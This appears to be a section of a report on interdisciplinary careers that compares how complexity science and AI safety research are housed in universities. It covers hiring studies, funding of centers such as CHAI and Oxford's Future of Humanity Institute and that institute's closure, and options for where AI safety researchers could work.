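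### What larger studies of careers show

No one seems to have compared complexity scientists with similar researchers who stayed in one discipline. But several large studies of interdisciplinary researchers in general mostly find a penalty early in their careers.

The largest study of hiring, Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore's *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, covers 107,039 tenure-track professors at American universities between 2011 and 2023. It divides academia into 116 fields and finds that 37% of the professors worked in a different field from their doctorate. These professors took an average of 7.1 years after the doctorate to get a tenure-track post, compared with 5.4 years for those who stayed in their field. They were 6.3% more productive over their first five years in the post.

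The delay looks real, since it was statistically significant in 38 fields and no field showed a significant difference in the other direction. But the data include only people who eventually became professors, and leave out those who tried to change fields and left academia. The penalty for trying to change fields may therefore be larger than the data show, and the higher productivity may partly reflect how hard it was to get in.

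About 77% of these professors worked on the same topics before and after the move, and 43% had already been publishing on the topics of the field that hired them. The physicists who became epidemiologists followed a similar path. A department may not mind that a candidate's doctorate is in another field if the candidate's papers are clearly in its subject.

The most detailed evidence on researchers whose own work crosses disciplines comes from biomedicine. In *Slow convergence*, Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) followed 154,021 people who earned doctorates between 1970 and 2013. They scored each paper by the share of its references that were to other disciplines, and used each person's papers from around the time of the dissertation to measure how interdisciplinary they were at the start of their career.

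Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% of researchers had stopped publishing within about eight years, while it took more than 20 years for half of moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop. This difference is much bigger than the delay in hiring, but part of it may come from the data. Berkes and colleagues took publication histories from PubMed, which mainly covers biomedicine, and counted a career as over after five years without a paper. Someone who moved from biology to computer science and published only there could be counted as having quit, and the most interdisciplinary people are the most likely to make such a move.

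The same study found that interdisciplinary papers were less likely to be "flops", defined as papers with 11 citations or fewer. Most of this advantage comes from citing other disciplines at all. A paper with no outside references was about 18 percentage points more likely to flop than one with a few, but raising the share of outside references from 20% to 60% lowered the risk by less than two points. A modest amount of interdisciplinary work can therefore bring most of the benefit, while the shortest publishing careers were among the researchers who did the most.

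Prestigious universities seem especially cautious about hiring interdisciplinary researchers. *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that newly hired professors at top universities tended to have done doctoral research that was less interdisciplinary. This was particularly true of people with doctorates from top universities who stayed in their field. The more interdisciplinary researchers who did get such jobs tended to be more productive in the long run. This could mean that top universities undervalue interdisciplinary researchers, or that they hire only exceptional ones.

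People with interdisciplinary dissertations also earned less in their first year after the doctorate, according to *Dissertators with Distantly Related Foci Face Divergent Near-Term Outcomes* (Kniffin, Hanks and colleagues, 2021), which used a survey of nearly everyone who earned an American doctorate from 2001 to 2016. Among these interdisciplinary graduates, those in lower-paying fields tended to earn more if they combined distant subjects, while those in higher-paying fields tended to earn the most if they stayed narrow. A sociologist who learns network modeling may therefore earn more, while an economist who takes up anthropology may earn less. But first-year pay is a crude measure, because a postdoc usually earns less than a researcher at a company, whatever the subject.

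The evidence on grants is mixed. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore cite earlier research in which interdisciplinary proposals had lower initial success rates. Berkes and colleagues cite similar findings, but also a study in which interdisciplinary researchers eventually won more grants and more money. Both findings may be true if reviewers distrust an unknown applicant who crosses disciplines but trust an established one.

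How well this evidence fits a complexity scientist depends on where they look for work. A physicist who models markets and gets a job in a physics department has not changed fields, so the delay of nearly two years doesn't apply. The findings on interdisciplinary research are more relevant, since other physicists will be judging papers about finance. If the same physicist applies to a business school, the study of hiring applies better. Most of this evidence is also American, while many of Li Vigni's interviewees worked in Europe.

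The findings do suggest that timing matters. Berkes and colleagues found that people who began in one discipline tended to broaden their work over their careers, while those who began with the most interdisciplinary work tended to narrow theirs. Complexity centers suit the first group well, because a tenured affiliate can spend a few weeks a year on complex systems at almost no risk. A postdoc who spends three years on them must then persuade a department to hire an outsider.

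This also hurts the field, because people who leave research early can't train anyone. In biomedicine, new graduates were less interdisciplinary than the researchers already working. If the same is true of complexity science, the field depends on continuing to attract mid-career scientists from disciplines it doesn't control.

### Would departments have solved the problem?

Departments would have created permanent jobs, but not necessarily for people with doctorates in complexity. Computational biology is a useful comparison because it also applies mathematics and computers to another subject. In Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore's data, it takes in 61 more people from other fields than it sends to them for every 100 professors it employs, so at least 61% of its professors have doctorates in something else. Small fields generally hire more outsiders than large ones do.

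A department of complexity science might likewise have hired mostly physicists and computer scientists. That would have helped many of the people Li Vigni interviewed, who have doctorates in established subjects and want somewhere to keep working across them. The joint posts at Michigan offer this on a small scale. But a discipline that employs its own graduates would have taken much longer to develop.

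### Three views of what happened

In a 2020 article, Li Vigni argued that SFI had tried to establish a new discipline and failed. Feliciangeli summarizes the methods Li Vigni identified, which included using the founders' fame and contacts, encouraging popular books, raising money from companies and foundations, and starting summer schools and journals. These made complexity science well known but couldn't make universities create degrees and professorships, so the field never became able to reproduce itself.

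In his 2021 article, Li Vigni argues that complexity science survives anyway because it works as a scientific platform. The name partly refers to railway platforms, where people meet briefly before traveling on. Researchers come together under the complexity label, exchange tools and support, and return to their own disciplines in a stronger position. Li Vigni gives two reasons why they seldom conflict. The life and social scientists who join already know the field's numerical methods or want to learn them, and members who are marginal in their own disciplines need allies to gain legitimacy. The vague definition of a complex system also helps, because it lets people who study cells and people who study stock markets belong to the same institute.

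Many members of the field take a third view, that complexity is a way of thinking and never needed departments. The Santa Fe Institute made a similar argument on its 30th anniversary, saying that no single discipline has the methods to explain the world economy, the origin of life or the growth of cities. On this view, a department of complexity would only add another barrier between disciplines.

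Li Vigni's two arguments are compatible, since one is about what the founders failed to build and the other is about what the members got instead. His claim that looseness helps the field last is harder to establish. Complexity science has survived for four decades, but that might be because other departments paid most of its members' salaries. He doesn't compare it with a similar field that drew its boundaries tightly and disappeared. He also thought in 2021 that the field was losing momentum, so looseness may have helped it survive but not grow.

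People who say the field never needed departments and people who call it a failed discipline disagree mainly about its history. SFI's founders planned to grant doctorates and employ a large permanent staff. The institute's *Bulletin* began to describe complexity more as a way of thinking only at the end of the 1990s, after SFI had given up on its general theory. The claim that departments were never needed therefore looks like a later adjustment in the founders' case, though it may be accurate for someone who joined in 2010 and never wanted a new discipline.

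Li Vigni writes in *Hayek at the Santa Fe Institute* that SFI's founders conceived it as an agile organization that would have to keep raising its own money in a competitive environment. This is hard to reconcile with a plan for forty endowed professorships, but the founders disagreed about how large the institute should be, and some may have wanted it small from the start.

On other points, people who talk about failure and people who talk about a way of thinking are answering different questions, because a field can be right about how to do research and still have no reliable way to employ researchers. Understanding an epidemic may well take several disciplines, as SFI's argument implies, but the people who study it still need salaries, and someone has to decide whether to give them tenure.

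Li Vigni and Feliciangeli also disagree about motives. Li Vigni emphasizes strategy, because his interviewees used the label when it brought money or allies and dropped it when it might hurt them. Feliciangeli found less calculation in Vienna. The researchers there knew that choosing complexity science could harm their careers, and most had chosen it out of curiosity, by chance, or because they wanted to work on problems that mattered to society. The disagreement may partly reflect whom they interviewed. Li Vigni spoke to many founders and fundraisers, for whom strategy is part of the job, while Feliciangeli spoke mostly to working researchers at one well-funded center. It may also reflect people's tendency to describe their own motives favorably.

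Complexity science has failed as a discipline by the standard its founders set, and nearly all the members Li Vigni interviewed had stopped expecting it to become one. Its members still publish, meet and win grants, so it hasn't failed as a research community. Senior scientists with secure jobs get most of the benefits of working without departments, and younger ones bear more of the risk, so when someone says the field never needed departments, it matters whether their own job is secure.

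### A field that wanted open borders

Genetic toxicology, the study of how chemicals and other agents damage genes, shows that a field can do without departments on purpose. In *Chemical Consequences* (2004), the sociologist Scott Frickel calls it an "interdiscipline", a field that maintains itself through regular exchange with other fields. He insists that interdisciplines are not disciplines at an early stage of development. Their members keep the boundaries "purposefully porous" because they want people from outside the field to join.

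Scientists had known since the 1940s that some chemicals cause mutations, but geneticists mostly used these chemicals as laboratory tools. In the late 1960s a small group of them began to warn that food additives, pesticides, drugs and cosmetics might be damaging human genes unnoticed, because standard safety tests did not check for such damage. Early in 1969 they founded the Environmental Mutagen Society. It had 87 members that June and 452 a year later, and the scientists involved came from more than thirty disciplines and departments. By 1976, researchers in North America, Europe and Asia had added eight more societies and four journals.

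Allen (2005), reviewing the book, credits the field's rise to committed scientists, helped by new money, new laboratories, environmental activism and government interest. Frickel puts more weight on the scientists' own campaign, which he sees as a social movement. They testified before Congress, gave public lectures and ran training workshops. Funding cuts also played a part, alongside the new money. Federal support for basic research fell by 10% in real terms between 1968 and 1971, which gave geneticists at government laboratories a reason to take up work with clearer public benefits.

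| | Genetic toxicology | Complexity science |
|---|---|---|
| Original aim | Protect people from chemicals that cause mutations | Find a general theory of complex systems |
| Early base | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in Tennessee | A private institute, founded largely by scientists from Los Alamos |
| Leading disciplines | Genetics | Physics and computer science |
| Open boundaries | Intended | Open to any subject from the start, but with plans for a new discipline until the mid-1990s |
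| Main employers | Government laboratories and agencies, with others in universities and industry | University departments |
| Source of steady demand | Safety testing of new chemicals | None for the field as a whole |

Both fields began among scientists with ties to national laboratories, relied on well-connected leaders, and mostly rearranged knowledge from older disciplines. In both, one or two disciplines had more influence than the rest. Some geneticists worried that they would lose control of the Environmental Mutagen Society if it took on other kinds of environmental harm, so even people who wanted open disciplinary borders disagreed about how open they should be.

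Li Vigni considered calling complexity science an interdiscipline but decided against it. One reason he gives is that complexity science unites many fields, while genetic toxicology united only two. This is not very convincing, because Frickel counted thirty or more disciplines and departments in genetic toxicology. Li Vigni's better reason is that genetic toxicologists organized around a practical problem, while complexity scientists organized around a theory.

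Genetic toxicologists worked on a practical problem, and federal laboratories and agencies hired them to tell whether chemicals were dangerous. In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which made mutation tests part of what the Environmental Protection Agency required for new chemicals. Companies with new products then needed people to run those tests, whether or not any university had a department of genetic toxicology.

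No law requires anyone to consult a complexity scientist, and it is hard to imagine one that would, because the subject is too broad. A specialty within the field has a better chance. The closest parallel to the genetic toxicologists is the computational epidemiologists, who found jobs in public health. Both groups were hired because they were useful against a specific danger, and they worked under a name that employers understood.

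## Can AI safety spread through universities in the same way?

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or goals their designers never intended. It includes technical work, such as testing models and finding out how they reach their answers, and research on how companies and governments should control AI systems.

AI safety researchers, like complexity scientists, work in many disciplines. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, runs a directory called the *AI Existential Safety Community*. In April 2024, the directory listed 34 professors. Most were computer scientists, but they included a physicist, a philosopher and a mathematician. It covers only people who joined, so the total number of professors working on AI safety must be higher.

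### The centers and who pays for them

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Its main known funder is the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy first granted CHAI $5,555,550, according to its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, and later recommended another $11,955,246 over five years.

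Professors at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) have their main jobs in ordinary departments. The center's *Our People* page lists Emma Pierson, for example, as an assistant professor of computer science who also belongs to two other Berkeley research groups. CHAI invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2026). Yet after ten years and $17.5 million, it still can't promise its researchers permanent jobs. UC Berkeley (2026) advertised a research scientist position at CHAI that paid $124,200 to $156,000 and lasted one year, with any extension depending partly on funding.

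The Stanford Center for AI Safety looks to companies for money. Its *Industry Affiliates Program* offers memberships at $50,000, $150,000 and $300,000 a year. The top level includes help with recruiting students and involvement in two research themes, and members can pay $75,000 more to send a visiting scholar. The center publishes its results openly, so members can't buy exclusive access to them, but they may gain some influence over which questions researchers study.

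The University of Cambridge has had a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2012. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, came from an Oxford institute with similar interests, so the idea spread partly through people who moved, as complexity science did from Santa Fe. Cambridge also helped start the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2016. Its ordinary departments do safety research too. The university's *PhD Studentship in Monitoring and Increasing LLM Safety* (2026) advertised a fully funded doctorate on language models in the engineering department.

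The newest large center, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, is also the most like a complexity center. It launched in November 2026 and is based at Binghamton University. More than 80 researchers across the state will stay at their home institutions and share computers through Empire AI, a state-backed project, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026).

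Hoodline's *New York Unveils Nation's First Independent AI Research Center at SUNY Binghamton* (2026) reported a $30 million donation for the center led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and $25 million from the State University of New York (SUNY). SUNY wants the center to be the nation's "only public academic center" for basic technical research on AI safety, although CHAI has done such research for a decade at Berkeley, which is also a public university.

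### Doctorates and short programs

Britain is training doctoral students in AI safety with the same kind of grant that it once used for complexity science. King's College London and Imperial College London share one center, and students register with the university that employs their main supervisor, according to the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI's *Training the next generation of experts*. The University of York's newer center, SAINTS, expected its first students in the 2024–25 academic year. It is one of 12 AI centers that share £117 million from the national funding agency, UKRI, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts*. The average is almost £10 million per center, but most of the others apply AI to subjects such as health care and farming.

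The University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* calls the program the first in the UK to combine several disciplines and focus solely on AI safety. Its students learn to show that autonomous systems, such as robots, remain safe as they and their surroundings change. The London center focuses on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge in explicit statements that people can check, according to the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI's *PhD programme*. The Cambridge student will study language models, which don't represent knowledge that way. Students at all three places could call themselves AI safety researchers but have little training in common.

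Fixed-term grants are the bigger worry, because the British complexity programs closed when theirs ran out. UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence* describes an earlier round that gave £100 million to AI doctoral centers at 14 universities, for about 1,000 students over eight years. Partners added £78 million, but the universities put in only £23 million, about 11% of the total. They would have to pay far more to keep such programs going alone. King's College London now has another doctoral program, STaR-AI, which builds on the London center and draws supervisors from informatics, digital humanities and law. Support from those departments may make it more stable.

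Short programs can start faster. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which studied how to do the most good, ran a summer fellowship and a program for people about to begin doctorates in economics. It lists 14 places where alumni of the economics program have gone, including Berkeley, Chicago and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But the institute closed in July 2025. Nonprofits outside universities now provide much of the short training in AI safety. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months, and BlueDot Impact runs online courses.

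### Publications and a society

AI safety researchers need their own journals less than complexity scientists did. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at large machine learning conferences, and those conferences accept papers on safety. A young computer scientist can therefore work on safety and still publish where hiring committees look first.

Philosophers can do something similar. The Global Priorities Institute's website lists 13 works by philosophers on risks from AI. Five appeared in general philosophy journals, three of them in *Philosophical Studies*, and only one at a conference devoted to AI safety. The list shows that good journals will consider such work, but not that it is easy to publish, because several of the others were still working papers.

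Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded CHAI, chaired the committee that planned the field's society, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). It became a nonprofit in November 2024 and has more than 2,000 members, according to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian group that has joined as an affiliate. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has also joined. IASEAI's second conference, in Paris in 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to an enthusiastic Forbes column, *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

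IASEAI is more political than the Complex Systems Society. It wants governments to adopt enforceable rules for AI, and the talks at its 2026 meeting included one on an index of AI and human rights, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*. This may put off researchers who want a purely scientific society, but people from IBM and the AI company Hugging Face serve on one of its committees. IASEAI also relies on donors. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) records a grant of $1.95 million, or nearly $1,000 per member.

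### How Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was among the first university centers to study AI safety, and for some years the most famous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 with a three-year grant from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Its early work was largely on the ethics of improving human abilities. It turned to AI around 2010, and Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, *Superintelligence*, became a bestseller.

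The fullest insider account is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg was one of Bostrom's first hires, and he warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. He gives these figures for FHI's main funding.

| Source | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grants | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 |
| Oxford Martin School, future technology program | £1.2 million | 2012–2014 |
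| Amlin, an insurance company | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 |
| Private donors | £0.76 million | Before 2016 |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | 2018 |

The 2018 grant was about three times as large as the first four items combined. FHI grew to around 40 staff and started a two-year program for young researchers. But it left a large part of the grant unspent, because it belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring. The faculty had few administrators to handle new appointments, and in 2020 it stopped FHI from hiring or raising money.

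Relations had been poor for years. Sandberg writes that FHI once had to read and write 308 emails to receive a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. By then, most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers, and it was almost impossible to hire senior people in subjects that belonged to other faculties. FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's rules and became an independent organization.

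The faculty's side is harder to establish because its chair declined to be interviewed for Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Ough did find former staff who thought FHI had caused many of its own problems. Staff traveled without risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the university's system. They bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI before moving to Cambridge, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

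The two sides also disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Owen Cotton-Barratt, the head of the program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom as a thinker but criticized him for putting his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year.

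By mid-2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. He apologized, and Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August Oxford told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. According to Ough's sources, the university had meanwhile refused to discuss FHI's future with the staff, saying this was a matter for the director.

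Leaders of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) considered appointing a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty or leaving the university. None of this happened, partly because staff valued their connection to Oxford. Some staff suspected the philosophers of blocking the move to physics, but Ough gives no proof. The philosophy faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024, according to its closing statement.

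Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided on the closure after doing so. In another statement, in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, the university called it a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers. Bostrom told Ough that the university had said it was closing FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage it. He said the university had also told him that the email played no part, and Oxford has not contradicted his account.

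Both sides probably share the blame. Sandberg complains of "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy, but also admits that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics". The faculty had accepted a center that outgrew it and worked mostly on other subjects. A faculty that covered more of FHI's disciplines might have found the center easier to manage.

FHI's employment policy made it easy to close. The institute hired people for two or three years at a time and offered an extension to only about 30% of them. This let Bostrom take chances on unusual people, but it also let the faculty end the institute by waiting for contracts to run out. Oxford's complexity center, CABDyN, had good researchers but too little money. FHI didn't survive either, even though it had more money than it could spend.

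Better relations might not have been enough. Ough describes the Global Priorities Institute as less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand, and notes that it survived the same faculty's bureaucracy. But it closed the following year, and its website gives no reason. The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which shared offices with FHI for years, did better and has become the Uehiro Oxford Institute. Its departing head, Roger Crisp, remains a professor of moral philosophy, according to the University of Oxford's *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute*. Practical ethics is a recognized part of philosophy, so the faculty had a reason to keep people who work on it.

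### Five conditions for spreading without departments

The two fields compare as follows on five conditions that affect whether a field can spread this way.

| Condition | Complexity science | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of hosting | Low | Low for theory and policy, high for experiments on large models |
| Portable tools | Network theory and agent-based models, for many disciplines | Tests and training methods, mainly for people who build or use AI |
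| Credit in the home discipline | Uneven, and often weak for young researchers | Good in machine learning, uneven elsewhere |
| Variety of funders | Public agencies, donors and some companies | Growing, but several centers have relied on one foundation |
| Supply of jobs | Mostly in university departments | Companies, government bodies, nonprofits and departments |

AI safety looks stronger on credit and jobs. According to Sandberg, many AI researchers once doubted that safety was a real science, so FHI's members began publishing at AI conferences, which helped make safety research credible. The physicists who moved into epidemiology won acceptance in a similar way.

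Some of the tools have spread widely. Jan Leike, who had worked at FHI, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Ough writes that every major language model now depends on it. But the method also makes chatbots more pleasant to use, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it. A tool that only made models safer, and perhaps slower, might spread less easily.

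Law may create steadier demand for people trained in AI safety, as mandatory testing of chemicals did for genetic toxicology. New York's center opened shortly before new state rules on AI safety and transparency, which take effect in January 2027, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). Companies may need trained people to comply with the rules, or they may assign their existing staff.

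Funding is the condition most likely to cause trouble. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of FHI and gave CHAI $17.5 million, so a change of priorities at one foundation could have hurt centers in two countries. Funders now also include New York State, UKRI and the British government's fund for research on making AI behave as people intend, which Digital Watch's *Alignment Project to tackle safety risks of advanced AI systems* describes. Companies are also paying for more of the research, and some of them sell the technology the researchers are supposed to examine.

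### Computers, companies and time

Some AI safety research needs far more computing power than complexity science does. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British AI safety and security researchers computing worth $50 million a year for five years, according to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026). That is at least 200 times what the Santa Fe Institute spent on technology in either 2019 or 2020. Several institutions will share the computing, including Imperial and a laboratory that Imperial founded with Oxford and University College London.

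The gift shows how much such research can cost. Its computing time can't pay a professor's salary, and the researchers will need another source of computing after five years. They may also hesitate to criticize NVIDIA, although there is no sign that the company has asked for influence over their results.

Researchers also need models to study. Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine the numbers inside it. The developers of the most capable models usually let outsiders send questions and read the answers but not look inside. Unlike a complexity scientist studying an ant colony, a professor who wants to know how such a model reaches a decision therefore needs a company's permission. Government bodies can get more access. Carrillo reports that Britain's AI Security Institute will test new models from developers such as OpenAI before release.

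The AI companies are also major employers of safety researchers. Leike led safety research at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic, and Ough writes that many other people from FHI went to AI companies. These jobs make a doctorate in AI safety less risky than one in complex systems. But they can also leave universities short of teachers, because a company can offer higher pay, more computing power and the newest models. If Shalizi is right, complexity science relied on physicists who could not find jobs in physics. AI safety may instead have too few of its best people staying at universities to train others.

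Many AI safety researchers also think they have little time. Bostrom now prefers short projects to books because he expects AI with human-level abilities soon. A student who started at York in 2024 will probably finish around 2028, and a new assistant professor typically waits about six years for a tenure decision. New York's center launched ten months after the state announced it, largely because its researchers already had jobs. Short timelines therefore favor affiliates over new departments. Doctoral training is still useful, because students do research while they learn and the forecasts may be wrong.

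### Where should AI safety researchers work?

Some researchers think AI safety belongs inside machine learning departments. Russell has argued that safety should be part of what it means to build AI well, just as civil engineers don't treat keeping bridges up as a separate subject. The history of complexity science gives this view some support. A method helps a discipline most when its ordinary members use it, and a computer scientist in a computer science department already has a route to tenure. But the arrangement suits technical research best. A philosopher would have trouble getting tenure in a machine learning department, and so would a lawyer or political scientist who studies how to regulate AI.

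Supporters of dedicated units say the subject needs several disciplines working together. York's program makes this argument and aims to create a lasting community. Sandberg adds that academic funders prefer subjects with a clear home and a record of success, which a new field lacks, so its first researchers need some protection. FHI's history supports his point about protection, since its researchers took up AI risk years before most universities did.

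But who controls the jobs matters a great deal. Michigan's complexity center shares tenured posts with departments in the same large college, while FHI had temporary staff and sat in a faculty that covered only one of FHI's disciplines. A university that wants a lasting AI safety center would do better to copy Michigan. It could begin with two or three shared posts, in computer science and law for example, and agree in writing on who votes on tenure and where each professor goes if the center closes. A separate doctorate could wait until the university could afford to keep it running without a grant.

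The third option is to rely mainly on nonprofits and companies. Bostrom told Ough that he wishes he had ended FHI himself in 2019 or 2020, and Sandberg writes that the governance team has had great success since leaving Oxford. Independent organizations can hire quickly, pay what they like and take people without the usual academic qualifications, and companies have the computers and the models.

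The Santa Fe Institute was independent too, but it still needed universities. AI safety nonprofits can run short courses, and companies can teach new staff on the job, but both still recruit many people trained at universities. Companies also have a stake in what their safety researchers find. A company can't fire a tenured professor for publishing an embarrassing result about its model, though it may deny the professor access to the next one.
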